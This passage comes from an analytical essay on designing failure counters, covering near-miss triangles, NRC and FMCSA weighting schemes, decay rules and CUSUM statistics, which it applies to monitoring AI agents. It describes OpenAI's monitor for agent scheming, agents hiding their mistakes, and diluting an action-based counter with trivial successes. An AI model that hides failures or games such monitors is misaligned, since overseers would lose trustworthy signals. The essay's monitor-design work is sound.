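The mining results fit a proposal by the safety researcher Andrew Hale, which Wright describes, to use a separate triangle for each kind of accident. A near miss belongs in a triangle only if the same sequence of events could have gone on to cause that kind of major accident. Most sequences stop early because somebody notices the problem or a barrier works, and some could never have caused more than a bruise.

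At one Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that almost all the injuries that led to lost working time happened away from the chemical process, for instance on the stairs. Tinline and a co-author compared several chemical plants in 1993 and found little or no correlation between such injuries and escapes of dangerous material. Wright correctly objects that their study compared only numbers and therefore can't show whether the injuries and escapes have different causes. But the result is still evidence against using the number of injuries to predict escapes.

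In March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded and killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of good process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases.

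Injury rates mostly measure things like slips, strains and cuts. A refinery can reduce those with better gloves and handrails while its tower alarms stay broken. At Texas City, the more relevant warnings were the several releases of flammable vapour from the same stack in the previous decade. Even one of those releases was probably better evidence of the coming explosion than many sprains.

The American Petroleum Institute responded with a standard, API RP 754, which it first published in 2010. It sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers:

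- Tier 1 covers the most serious unplanned releases of material.
- Tier 2 covers smaller releases.
- Tier 3 covers demands on the safety systems, such as a relief valve opening or the process going beyond a safe operating limit.
- Tier 4 covers how well the site looks after its defences, for example whether it has fallen behind on inspections.

The tiers still form a triangle, but each one is a step towards the same kind of accident, so a worker's hand cut on a tool isn't counted in any of them. This makes it much more plausible that the lower tiers predict the top one, but a company would still have to check this against its own records.

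Many workplaces have no such list and have to judge each incident separately. In Business Insurance's *Employers urged to look within for safety shortfalls*, Joy Inouye of the Campbell Institute, a workplace-safety research group, advised employers to look through all their incidents for those that could have caused serious injury or death. Manuele says frequent accidents may point to severe ones if they involve a source of high energy, such as powered vehicles or electricity.

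It is hard to judge consistently how serious an incident could have been. When British train drivers rated the incidents they reported to a confidential scheme, they said a third could have killed somebody. Wright suggests they may have exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, or imagined everything going wrong at once. The scheme's administrators tried their own rating system, which also proved unreliable.

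The rating can also hide evidence that a counter should include. Wright notes that when a train passes a red signal where the track layout makes a collision impossible, the railway records no potential for death or damage. Yet the driver may have made the same mistake as one who passed a red signal at a busy junction. A counter that adds up harm can reasonably ignore the harmless case, but one meant to detect a hidden defect should count both.

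### What the figures on AI agents can show

The same problem arises when an AI agent deletes the wrong database in a test environment. No customer loses anything, but the mistake would be serious in the live system, and it may well happen there next. Because the amount of harm depended on the environment, the agent's action is better evidence of what it might do later.

OpenAI sorts alerts about its internal coding agents by severity. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reported that OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of records of agents at work over about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to people for review. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes problems such as coherent scheming, where an agent systematically pursues a hidden aim. IT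 Brief UK gave the same figures and added that many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate testing.

These figures can't show whether moderate alerts predict the most serious ones, because none of the most serious ones occurred. They also don't rule out a ratio like Heinrich's. If there were one top-level case for every 330 moderate alerts, the chance of seeing none alongside 1,000 moderate alerts would be about 5%, or about 22% if half of those alerts came from tests and only 500 were real. The figures also come from the monitor's first five months, and more capable agents could behave differently.

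A better test would follow the design of the mining study. A developer would count each kind of minor failure for every agent or model version in one period, then check which agents or versions had serious failures in the next, allowing for how much work each had done. The developer would need to keep the kinds separate, because refused attempts to upload private data might predict a data leak, while failed software tests might only show that the agent was working on difficult code.

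Serious failures are rare, so a developer might have to wait a long time for enough of them. The developer could also count actions that would have caused serious harm if a safeguard hadn't blocked them. These are the closest equivalent to a roof fall that hits nobody and, judging by the mining evidence, a better starting point than the total of all minor failures.

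## Setting how many minor failures equal one major failure

Codex and Claude Code give every refused action the same weight. A counter that mixes minor and major failures needs a rule for how many minor failures equal one major failure. The right number depends on whether the total is supposed to measure evidence or harm. The US regulators of nuclear reactors and trucking companies both set such numbers and later decided to change them.

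### Weights based on evidence

If failures are evidence that a system is unsafe, a failure should count for more when it is much more common in unsafe systems than in safe ones. Suppose unsafe systems have minor failures twice as often as safe systems, and major failures 100 times as often. By Bayes' rule, each minor failure then doubles the odds that the system is unsafe, and each major failure multiplies them by 100.

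A counter adds its weights instead of multiplying them. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the right weight for a failure is

w = ln(rate in unsafe systems ÷ rate in safe systems).

This gives a minor failure a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, and a major failure a weight of ln 100, or 4.61. About 6.6 minor failures therefore equal one major failure, if they are independent. Six minor failures multiply the odds by 64, and seven multiply them by 128.

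Time without failures is also evidence, because an unsafe agent would probably have failed more often. In the earlier example, healthy agents averaged 2 minor failures a week and defective ones 6. Each failure adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log odds of a defect, and each week subtracts 4, the difference between the two averages. Six failures in a week therefore add a net 2.59, which multiplies the odds by about 13 and gives the same 41% chance of a defect as before. When the rolling window has a fixed length, the subtraction is the same for every agent, so the designer can allow for it in the threshold. A total that lasts for a whole session, like Claude Code's, has no fixed correction because sessions vary in length.

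To estimate the rates, a developer needs records of agents already known to be safe or unsafe. Suppose the unsafe agents had 100 minor failures and 5 major ones in 50 weeks of work, while the safe agents had 1,000 minor failures and 1 major one in 1,000 weeks. These figures give the ratios of 2 and 100. The second ratio is fragile, since one more major failure among the safe agents would halve it to 50. The exchange rate would fall only from 6.6 to 5.6, because it depends on the logarithm of that ratio.

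The developer can't use the same failures both to set the weights and to decide which agents are unsafe. If "unsafe" just means "had a major failure", safe agents will have none by definition, and the weight of a major failure will be infinite. Somebody has to judge the agents in another way, for example by investigating a sample of them in detail.

The exchange rate is most sensitive when minor failures are only slightly commoner in unsafe agents:

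| How much commoner minor failures are in unsafe agents | Minor failures equal to a major one that is 100 times commoner | Minor failures equal to a major one that is 1,000 times commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 25.3 | 37.9 |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| 2 times | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |

A failure that is equally common in both groups should have zero weight. The weight can even be negative, because an agent that reports its own mistakes may have more recorded failures than one that hides them, and the one that hides them is probably more dangerous.

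A designer can also use the formula in reverse to check weights chosen by intuition. The worked example at the start gave 1 point to a minor failure, 3 to a moderate one and 10 to a major one. If minor failures are twice as common in unsafe agents as in safe ones, those weights imply that moderate failures are 8 times as common and major ones 1,024 times. If the designer doubts the last figure, they should give major failures fewer points or accept that the weights measure something other than evidence.

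### Five failures from one cause

The calculation so far assumes that each failure is independent evidence. Suppose that a wrong server address makes an agent's uploads fail, and that 20% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones have this fault. Any agent with the fault fails five times in a row. Five failures are then twice as likely to come from an unsafe agent as from a safe one, but one failure would have given the same evidence. The correct combined weight for all five is therefore 0.69.

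A counter that treats the five failures as independent adds 3.47 to the natural log-odds that an agent is unsafe, which multiplies the odds by 32. If 5% of agents are unsafe, the five failures should raise the probability that this agent is unsafe from 5% to about 10%, but the counter's total implies 63%.

Repeats usually give a little more information about whether an agent is unsafe. If unsafe agents try again after 90% of refusals and safe agents after 80%, each repeat adds ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8), or 0.12. The first failure and four repeats then add up to 1.16, a third of what the simple counter adds for the same five failures.

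One remedy is to count each cause once, but the cause is rarely known when a failure happens. A rough substitute is to count each type of failure once per task. This will sometimes discard real evidence, because an agent can make the same type of mistake twice for different reasons.

### Weights based on harm

If the total is a budget for harm, one major failure equals however many minor failures do the same amount of harm. Customers lose the same amount from a thousand overcharges whether one bug caused them all or each had its own cause. The discount for failures with a common cause therefore belongs only in a counter that measures evidence.

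The same failure can have very different harm and evidence weights. A blocked attempt to upload customer records has a harm weight of zero but may have a large evidence weight. A rounding error that costs each customer a few pence may have a large harm weight but a small evidence weight. If a designer gives each failure a single weight for "seriousness", the two are mixed, and the total is neither a probability nor an amount of harm.

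It is cleaner to use evidence weights to estimate the chance that the agent is unsafe, then multiply that chance by the damage an unsafe agent could do. An agent that can make payments should face a lower threshold than one that drafts emails, but being able to move money doesn't make an agent's failures stronger evidence that it is unsafe.

### When no number of minor failures is enough

Under either kind of weight, enough minor failures will match any major one, which is sometimes the wrong result. In the earlier example, a defective agent had a 1 in 100 chance of a major failure each week. Any number of minor failures could only prove that the agent had this defect, so they could never justify an estimate above 1 in 100. If a leaked password reveals a different defect, with a 1 in 5 chance of another major failure within a week, no number of those minor failures is equivalent to the leak.

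The simple sum is wrong here because it relies on agents being either safe or unsafe, when they may be unsafe in several ways. A designer can keep a separate total for each kind of defect, limit how much minor failures can contribute, or leave them out of the total. The argument against summing is weaker for harm. A company would never stop an agent for small losses, however large their sum, if it strictly followed the feeling people may have that no number of small losses equals a death.

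### White and yellow findings at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has supervised reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. *Recommendation to Revise the Definition of Degraded Cornerstone* (Satorius, 2015) describes the process and proposes changing how many minor failures equal one major failure. Satorius was the NRC's executive director for operations.

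The programme divides safety into seven "cornerstones", such as emergency preparedness and the systems that limit an accident. It groups these into three areas: reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards. Each inspection finding receives a colour, as does each performance indicator that plant owners report. Green is the least serious, followed by white, yellow and red. A white result has "low-to-moderate" safety significance and a yellow one "substantial" significance.

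In the three cornerstones closest to reactor accidents, the colour depends on how much a problem raises the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. White means an increase of between 1 and 10 in a million per year, and yellow means a larger increase, up to the threshold for red. The weights are therefore a kind of harm weight. They measure added risk, not what the problem reveals about the plant's management.

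A table called the Action Matrix sets the response. One white result puts a plant in Column 2, which brings an extra inspection of about 40 hours. One yellow result puts it in Column 3, where the inspection takes about 200 hours. Until the change, two white results in the same cornerstone or three in the same broad area also put a plant in Column 3. Two yellows or one red put it in Column 4, as did some combinations of lasting or widespread problems.

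Under an older version of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, part of its inspection manual, a finding normally counted for four quarters, though the NRC could hold it open longer. A cornerstone that stayed degraded for five quarters in a row could move the plant to Column 4, unless the only findings left in the fifth quarter were ones the NRC had held open.

The NRC had no documented technical basis for equating two whites with one yellow. People who helped create the programme told a working group that an expert panel had considered a range of numbers and made a conservative choice. In 2002 the NRC's staff had defended the panel's refusal to calculate the number. They thought arithmetic was an inappropriate way to define the response, because a white finding could be almost green, at 1.1 in a million, or almost yellow, at 9.9 in a million.

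By 2015 the working group had more data. The 21 white findings from 2011 to 2014 had raised the frequency of core damage by an average of 4.4 in a million per year each. Two average findings add up to 8.8, just below the yellow boundary of 10, and three add up to 13.2. The group also added up the actual figures for plants that had reached Column 3 with two whites, and none had crossed the boundary. It recommended requiring three whites for Column 3.

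Three average white findings therefore equal the mildest possible yellow finding, which is less serious than a typical one. It would take about nine average whites to match a yellow finding of 40 in a million. Adding the figures also assumes that the problems don't make each other worse. If a pump and its backup are faulty at the same time, the combined risk can be much greater than the sum.

### Whether two white findings reveal a badly run plant

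Two white findings are also worrying because they may reveal weaknesses elsewhere in the plant, which the arithmetic doesn't account for. The working group looked for signs of such weaknesses in ten years of inspection reports. It found enough documented evidence of significant weaknesses in how the owner ran the plant for most of the sampled plants with three whites or a yellow, but too little for most plants in Column 3 because of two whites. At one plant with three whites, the owner had drawn up 145 actions to deal with the causes.

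Some NRC staff disputed this comparison. The inspectors hadn't written their reports to answer that question, and plant owners had time to fix problems before the inspectors arrived. Satorius acknowledged that the group's judgments were subjective.

Since 2000, two white results alone had sent 31 plants to Column 3. Only 6 would have ended up there anyway because of further results. The other 25 may never have been in serious decline, which would support the change. But staff who opposed it argued that preparing for the 200-hour inspection stops a plant from getting worse. If so, the 25 plants are evidence that the old rule worked. The figures can't show which explanation is right, because the NRC had no similar group of plants that it left alone after two whites.

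The opponents also noted that in 15 years the NRC had never made an exception to keep a plant with two white findings out of Column 3, though it had the power to. They argued that better risk models had made it harder for a problem to count as white, so each white finding now meant more than it did in 2000. This is a good reason to recheck any set of weights after changing how failures are classified. The NRC also hadn't assessed the change together with several others that reduced oversight, as some staff wanted.

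The Nuclear Energy Institute, the plant owners' trade association, had a different complaint. It said the rule encouraged owners to fight preliminary white findings aggressively, because a second one would have such serious consequences. Satorius thought requiring three white findings might lead to fewer disputes. Similar disputes could arise inside a company that builds agents, where a team close to a threshold has a strong reason to argue that its latest failure wasn't a failure.

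The commissioners approved the three-white rule on 2 December 2015. According to the NRC (2015), they also told the staff to develop new guidance to help identify weaknesses in a plant owner's performance. Satorius had proposed that after a second white in the same cornerstone, inspectors should review the owner's analysis of whether the two had a common cause. This is a sensible compromise. Two findings with one narrow cause, such as a bad batch of valves, are weak evidence about the rest of the plant, but two findings caused by poor maintenance may matter more than two unrelated ones.

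Under the new rule, whether a plant's white results are all in one cornerstone no longer affects entry to Column 3, because three whites in the same broad area were already enough and each cornerstone lies within one area. The old rule treated white results in one cornerstone as more worrying than the same number spread across several, which makes sense if failures are evidence of a shared weakness. Clustering still matters for Column 4. According to a list of plants in the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process*, by early 2017 an additional white finding had helped to give the Pilgrim plant a repeatedly degraded cornerstone and a heavier inspection.

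The NRC never adds up green findings. Satorius explained that they cover several orders of magnitude of risk, so an average would mean little. Two green findings with a risk of 0.9 in a million each would add up to a white one, but it would take a thousand at 0.001 in a million. The opponents of the change thought it inconsistent to use arithmetic for whites but not for greens. The NRC also kept the rule that two yellows equal one red, because it considered yellow findings serious and rare. It calculated only one of its ratios between colors and set the others by judgment.

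### How American trucking companies get their scores

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) uses far more weights. Its *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) explains how the agency scores trucking and bus companies, which it calls carriers, to decide which ones need attention. A bad score can lead to anything from a warning letter to an investigation. The system has seven categories, including unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance, working hours and past crashes.

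Within each category, every type of violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10. In some categories, a violation gets 2 extra points if an inspector orders the driver or vehicle off the road because of it. FMCSA then multiplies the severity weight by a time weight of 3 for violations in the last 6 months, 2 for those up to 12 months old and 1 for those up to 24 months old. It doesn't count violations older than that.

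For working hours and most other categories, the score is

score = Σ (severity weight × time weight) ÷ Σ (time weight of each inspection).

The sum in the denominator includes inspections that found no violations. The table below shows an imaginary carrier's score for compliance with working-hours rules after six inspections, calculated with severity weights that FMCSA published for these violations in 2018.

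| Age of inspection | Violation | Severity weight | Time weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Driver didn't certify the electronic log | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 months | None | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 months | No record of hours; driver ordered off the road | 5 + 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 11 months | None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 months | Driver had no supporting documents | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 20 months | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
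| Total | | | 12 | 24 |

The score is 24 ÷ 12, or 2.0. FMCSA ranks it among the scores of carriers with a similar number of inspections and converts the rank to a percentile, with 100 as the worst. For most carriers, the threshold for a working-hours alert is the 65th percentile. It is the 60th for many carriers of hazardous materials and the 50th for passenger carriers, because crashes in both groups tend to have worse consequences.

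Because the score is divided by inspections, it can fall even when a new inspection finds a minor violation. A new inspection that found another uncertified log would add 3 points to both the upper and lower sums, lowering the score from 2.0 to 1.8. A carrier with one violation of weight 1 in every inspection will always score 1.0, however many inspections it has. An inspector would have to find seven different 1-point violations in a single inspection to match the 7-point violation.

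FMCSA scores unsafe driving differently because speeding and similar offences are often the reason for the inspection. It divides the points for these offences by the number of vehicles, adjusted for mileage, so every new minor violation raises the score.

FMCSA also limits double counting. It counts each type of violation only once per inspection and caps the combined severity weight from one inspection at 30 per category before applying the time weight. But if an investigation finds a single "acute" violation, such as using a disqualified driver, the carrier gets an alert whatever its percentile.

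### Where the truck weights came from and whether they work

FMCSA's weights began as evidence weights. Experts sorted violations into groups, and analysts then used drivers' records to estimate how strongly each group was related to crashes. Enforcement staff adjusted the results for how bad the crashes would be, so the weights also reflect harm. Analysts then calculated scores from old data and checked them against carriers' crashes over the next 18 months. The weights are only comparable within a category, so a 5 for working hours doesn't represent the same risk as a 5 for maintenance.

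Later changes show how much still depended on judgment. In 2010 FMCSA recalibrated its weights for badly secured loads after carriers and police complained that a weight of 10 for every such violation was too high. In 2012, after complaints that some drivers' licences had been suspended over things like unpaid parking tickets, it arranged for inspectors to record whether a suspension was related to safety.

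FMCSA cites three tests of whether the scores predict crashes. In 2011 the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute found a strong relationship with crash risk in five of the seven categories. In 2012 the American Transportation Research Institute found that, in four of the five public categories, carriers with alerts had higher crash rates. Crash risk also rose with the number of alerts. In FMCSA's own 2014 test, carriers it had prioritised in at least one category had a future crash rate 79% higher than active carriers it had prioritised in none.

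The 79% figure overstates what minor violations can predict, because one of the seven categories is the carrier's past crashes. Even so, six of the seven categories in that test picked out carriers with above-average crash rates, and at least five of those six are based on violations. The scores seem good enough for deciding which carriers to inspect first, but none of these tests shows that a violation weighted 10 is ten times as informative as one weighted 1.

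The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) reported that only about 200,000 of 550,000 active carriers had enough data for a percentile ranking. The National Academies recommended developing a model based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. Such a model treats violations somewhat like exam questions and estimates from the data how strongly each one indicates a carrier's underlying safety, which is similar to weighting by evidence.

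FMCSA tried the method and rejected it because, according to its *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024), the model was too complex and couldn't accurately identify the carriers that needed attention. Most groups that commented on the decision supported it, partly because carriers and drivers need to understand their scores. The Truck Safety Coalition disagreed and suggested running the model alongside the existing system.

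### From ten weights to two

In the same notice, FMCSA approved a much simpler scale that gives every violation a weight of 1 or 2. The agency had found that recording whether a violation occurred mattered more than giving it a customised weight. Badly managed carriers tend to have many violations, both serious and trivial.

The formula for evidence weights suggests why a narrow scale could be enough. Suppose a violation with a weight of 1 is 1.5 times as common among dangerous carriers as among other carriers. A violation with a weight of 2 would then have to be 2.25 times as common, and one with a weight of 10 about 58 times as common, which seems implausible for most things an inspector finds at the roadside. FMCSA didn't use this argument, and its old weights also reflected the consequences of crashes.

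Several trade associations welcomed a simpler scale but feared that this one would no longer distinguish serious violations from trivial ones. One carrier, Roehl Transport, wanted paperwork violations that don't contribute to crashes to carry no weight. In the imaginary carrier's case, if the order to take the driver off the road earned a 2 and the other two violations a 1 each, the uncertified log would account for 3 of the carrier's 8 points, or 38%, up from 13% under the old weights.

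FMCSA replied with crash rates. The 1-or-2 scale did best of three simplified scales. Carriers prioritised under it had 6.95 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.00 nationally. The complete package of changes did better because it prioritised carriers with a higher rate, 7.77, which FMCSA says is 10% above the current system. That implies about 7.1 for the current system, slightly above the new scale's 6.95. If the figures are comparable, simplifying the weights did little harm, and the improvement came from the other changes.

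One of those changes, described in FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology*, combines more than 2,000 violation codes into about 100 groups, so that a carrier doesn't look worse because an inspector recorded one safety problem under several codes. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that this could hide flagrant offenders. FMCSA answered that finding a problem matters more than the number of ways an inspector documented it.

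Carriers also complained that states differ in how often they inspect trucks and record violations, so a score can depend on where a company operates. FMCSA tested a model that accounted for these differences and concluded that it wouldn't improve the selection of high-risk carriers. That finding doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a group's average crash rate can stay the same even if some individual carriers are treated unfairly.

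FMCSA left the launch date of the new scale to a later notice. Its June 2026 methodology document still uses weights from 1 to 10.

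## Choosing how long the counter remembers

Any counter needs a rule for discounting or dropping old failures. Under its older rules, the NRC normally counted a finding for four quarters, while FMCSA reduces a violation's weight in steps and drops it after two years. Five rules are common, and they give such different totals for the same failures that a threshold chosen for one will usually be wrong for another.

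### Five rules for old failures

A streak rule keeps the least. If R is the number of failures in a row, then

R = R + 1 after a failure, and R = 0 after a success.

One success erases everything before it, so an agent that fails every other action never gets past 1.

A lifetime total keeps everything:

L = Σ wᵢ, over all events since the counter started.

A failure total that never resets suits a fixed limit on total harm, since money that an agent lost last year is still lost. It is poor evidence about the agent's present state because almost any agent will eventually reach the limit, as with Claude Code's limit of 20 refusals in a long session.

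A rolling window counts each failure in full for W hours and then drops it, which is why two hours made such a difference in the 24-hour example.

Decay avoids the sudden expiry. With exponential decay, each failure loses half its remaining points every H hours:

D(t) = Σ wᵢ × 2^(−(t − tᵢ) ÷ H), over all events up to time t.

A leaky bucket is a variant that drains at a constant rate of d points an hour and stops at zero. When a failure of weight w arrives Δ hours after the previous one, the total becomes

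B = max(0, B − d × Δ) + w.

Both kinds of decay take less memory than a rolling window, because the counter stores only its latest total and the time of the last update, rather than the whole list of recent failures.

A CUSUM, or cumulative sum, changes after every result, good or bad:

C = max(0, C + s),

where the score s is positive for a failure and negative for a success. A success takes a little off the total instead of wiping it out.

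The table shows the result of applying each rule to the five failures from the 24-hour example, assuming the agent completes some acceptable actions between failures. The CUSUM counts all failures equally. The next part derives its scores, which are based on a normal failure rate of 1% and a bad rate of 10%.

| Rule | Total if the last failure comes at hour 26 | Total if it comes at hour 28 |
|---|---|---|
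| Streak | 1 | 1 |
| Lifetime total | 11 | 11 |
| 24-hour rolling window | 10 | 7 |
| Decay with a 12-hour half-life | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Leaky bucket draining 0.25 points an hour | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| CUSUM, 2 actions an hour | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| CUSUM, 10 actions an hour | 2.3 | 2.3 |

With decay, the two-hour delay changes the total by about 5%, compared with 30% for the rolling window. A small difference in timing can still decide the outcome, as it would here with a threshold of 5.7, but this is less likely than with the rolling window.

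A designer who switched from the window to decay but kept the old thresholds of 4, 7 and 10 would never freeze this agent's permissions, let alone stop it. One way to convert the thresholds is to compare the totals for a steady flow of failures. An agent that collects r points an hour averages a total of 24r in the window, but only 17.3r with a 12-hour half-life (H ÷ ln 2 = 17.3, where H is the half-life in hours). On that basis the thresholds become 2.9, 5.0 and 7.2. Even then, at hour 26 the agent would have its permissions frozen but would not be stopped, because most of its failures are at least half a day old. The two rules give those older failures different weights, and rescaling the thresholds doesn't remove that difference.

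The earlier agent, with one minor failure every two hours and forty minutes, never got past 9 points in the rolling window, and with decay its total levels off at about 7. In the leaky bucket, its total keeps rising and reaches 10 after three days, because the bucket drains only two thirds of a point between failures. A steady failure rate will eventually cause a trip if it is above the drain rate, and never will if it is below. The drain rate is therefore easy to interpret as the highest failure rate that the designer is willing to tolerate indefinitely.

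Lai's *Control Charts Based on Weighted Sums* studies a general rule for factory inspection that stops production when a weighted sum of recent results reaches a limit. The weights never increase as results age, and they reach zero after a fixed number of results. A rolling window is a special case that gives every result inside the window equal weight. FMCSA's weights of 3, 2 and 1 follow the same general pattern of declining with age.

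### How a CUSUM scores each result

Suppose an agent normally fails 1% of its actions, and the designer wants to know quickly if the rate has risen to 10%. A failure is ten times as likely at the bad rate as at the normal one, and a success is 0.90 ÷ 0.99 = 0.909 times as likely. As with the evidence weights for minor and major failures, logarithms turn these ratios into scores that the counter can add:

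- a failure scores ln(0.10 ÷ 0.01) = +2.30
- a success scores ln(0.90 ÷ 0.99) = −0.095

One failure therefore offsets about 24 successes. On average, the total falls by 0.07 per action at the normal failure rate and rises by 0.14 at the bad rate. It stays level when the agent fails about 4% of the time.

This explains the last two rows of the table. At 2 actions an hour, five failures in 26 hours is a failure rate of about 9%, and the total climbs to 6.9. At 10 actions an hour, the failure rate is about 2%, and the successes bring the total back to zero before each new failure.

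The floor at zero stops good results from offsetting later failures, while still letting them cancel earlier ones. Without it, 1,000 successes in a row would take the total to −95. If the agent then deteriorated to a 10% failure rate, the total would take about 660 more actions to get back to zero. With the floor, the total is always the largest sum of scores over any unbroken run of actions ending now, or zero if every such sum is negative. A CUSUM is in effect a rolling window whose starting point moves to wherever makes the recent record look worst.

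*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses a version that is easier to explain to an operator. Each action subtracts a fixed amount k from the total, and each failure also adds 1. For rates of 1% and 10%, k is 0.04, which is also the failure rate at which the total stays level on average. A leaky bucket follows the same rule but subtracts per hour instead of per action.

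Some actions are harder than others, and medicine has a way to account for this. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), surgery was the first major application of the pass-or-fail CUSUM, which tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved away from an acceptable level. Because some patients are much more likely to die than others, the risk-adjusted version in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) starts from each patient's expected risk. It can test whether the odds of a bad outcome have risen by a fixed ratio.

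The same adjustment would work for agents. A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds of failure by 11. On a harder task with a normal failure rate of 5%, the same ratio gives a score of +1.99 for a failure and −0.41 for a success. A failure counts for a little less and a success for four times as much, so an agent doesn't trip the breaker just because its tasks are hard. But the developer needs a fair estimate of each task's difficulty, and an estimate based on the agent's own recent failures would hide the deterioration that the counter should detect.

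A designer can also start a CUSUM above zero. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) calls this a headstart and notes that, like the threshold, it affects how long the chart runs before a trip. A headstart would make sense for a newly deployed agent that may be faulty from the start, much as Britain sets a lower limit for new drivers. It also makes early false trips more likely.

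### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides showed

The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954 for inspecting factory output. He showed how to calculate the average time before it trips, but didn't prove that no other rule could do better.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, gave the problem a precise form. A rule must run for at least A results on average before a false trip. Among the rules that meet this condition, the best has the shortest average delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least convenient moment after the least helpful history. The shortest possible delay is approximately

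ln A ÷ D,

where D is the average score per result after the change. Lorden proved that the CUSUM gets as close to this limit as any rule can when A is very large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that, by Lorden's measure, the CUSUM is exactly optimal and not just nearly so for very large A.

The formula shows how much a poor rule can delay detection. At a 1% failure rate, a streak rule that trips after three failures in a row takes about a million actions on average to trip by chance. If the failure rate rises to 10%, the rule still takes about 1,110 actions to trip. For the same rate of false trips, the formula gives 13.8 ÷ 0.144, or about 96 actions. The streak rule therefore takes more than ten times as long as necessary to detect a moderate decline.

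But if the agent gets stuck and fails every action, the streak rule trips after three failures and this CUSUM after about six. This is consistent with Moustakides, because the designer tuned the CUSUM for a failure rate of 10%, not 100%. The difference suggests that Codex is right to have both a streak rule and a total.

The proofs assume that results are independent, that the failure rate changes once and stays changed, and that the designer knows both the normal and the bad rate. AI agents often break these assumptions. For example, when an agent automatically retries a refused action, the results are no longer independent, and one misunderstanding followed by two retries adds 6.9 to the total instead of 2.3.

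Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that developers should monitor deployed language models in this way, but warns that a model's successive interactions depend on each other through the conversation, its tools and its users' reactions. Xie suggests looking for a change in how a score behaves given what came before it. This is sound in principle, but it requires estimating how interactions normally depend on each other as well as the normal failure rate.

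Getting the normal rate wrong is probably the more common problem. If the true rate is 5% rather than 1%, the CUSUM above drifts upwards even when nothing has changed, and it will trip every few hundred actions. For this situation, Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, fixed the delay for a known bad state and minimised false trips, whereas the usual approach fixes the rate of false trips and minimises the delay. Mei's approach could suit a developer who has a clear idea of what failure rate is unacceptable but is unsure what rate is normal.

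The best rule also depends on how performance is measured. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, review four formulations of the problem, including Lorden's worst case. In another, the designer knows how likely a fault is to start at each step, and the best rule tracks the probability that it has already started.

### Counters that nobody tuned

Many developers write a counter without thinking of it as a statistical test. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines AI systems that save a worked-out answer and reuse it when the same question comes up. A saved answer becomes wrong when the facts change, so some of these systems keep a score for each answer. They add a point when the answer proves useful, subtract one when it fails, and drop the answer when its score gets too low.

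If an answer's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, it still gains half a point per use on average, so a counter that lets credit build up may never drop it. Zhou and colleagues modelled two published systems of this kind and put the chance of keeping such an answer forever at at least 50% for ACE and at least 89% for ExpeL.

Limiting the credit isn't enough if successes and failures have equal weight. Zhou and colleagues proved that any counter with a floor is a CUSUM for some change, whether or not anyone chose it. If the normal failure rate is 5%, equal weights correspond to a jump to 95%. To detect a rise to 25%, a failure should count for about seven successes. With those weights, a counter set to wrongly drop a good answer about once in 160,000 uses needs 41 uses to detect the rise. Equal weights take 5.7 times as long.

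Zhou and colleagues also replayed 156 cases, across five small open models, in which a saved answer had gone out of date. With counters modelled on ExpeL and ACE, about half of these answers were still in use at the end. With a CUSUM whose scores were fitted to each answer, 2% were still in use, and the average delay was 67 uses instead of about 4,000.

These results assume an exact check on each answer, which is rarely available for an agent's work. AI assistants also drafted the proofs and ran the experiments, so the work needs independent checking. Quick detection isn't always worthwhile. In a test on real changes to Wikidata, most of them small, the simple counters gave answers 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall than a stricter system with a CUSUM, because slightly outdated answers are often still worth using.

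### Hours or actions

A window or a decay rate can be measured in hours or in actions. The two are equivalent only if the agent works at a steady pace.

With a time-based rule, an agent that has 9 points on Friday evening and does nothing all weekend starts Monday with a clean record, although nobody has fixed anything. With an action-based rule, the agent still has those points on Monday. But an agent that performs only a few actions a month could carry the same points for a year, by which time its developer may have replaced the underlying model.

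An agent can also dilute an action-based rule with trivial successes. If the window covers 50 actions, reading 50 harmless files pushes any earlier failure out of it. Codex largely avoids this because its window advances only when there is a new review. A CUSUM that counts actions needs the same protection, because 24 trivial successes would cancel a failure.

When the counter is meant to gather evidence about whether an agent is safe, its window is generally better measured in actions than in hours, because an idle hour adds no evidence. Hours make more sense when the limit depends on people, for example on how much damage an operator can repair in a day. A designer can also combine the two by counting failures over the last 200 actions but ignoring any that are more than 90 days old.

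### Google's use of a short and a long window

A short window reacts quickly but trips on brief disturbances. A long window avoids this, but its failure total stays above the threshold long after the trouble has ended. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its workbook on running reliable services, recommends using both to solve these problems.

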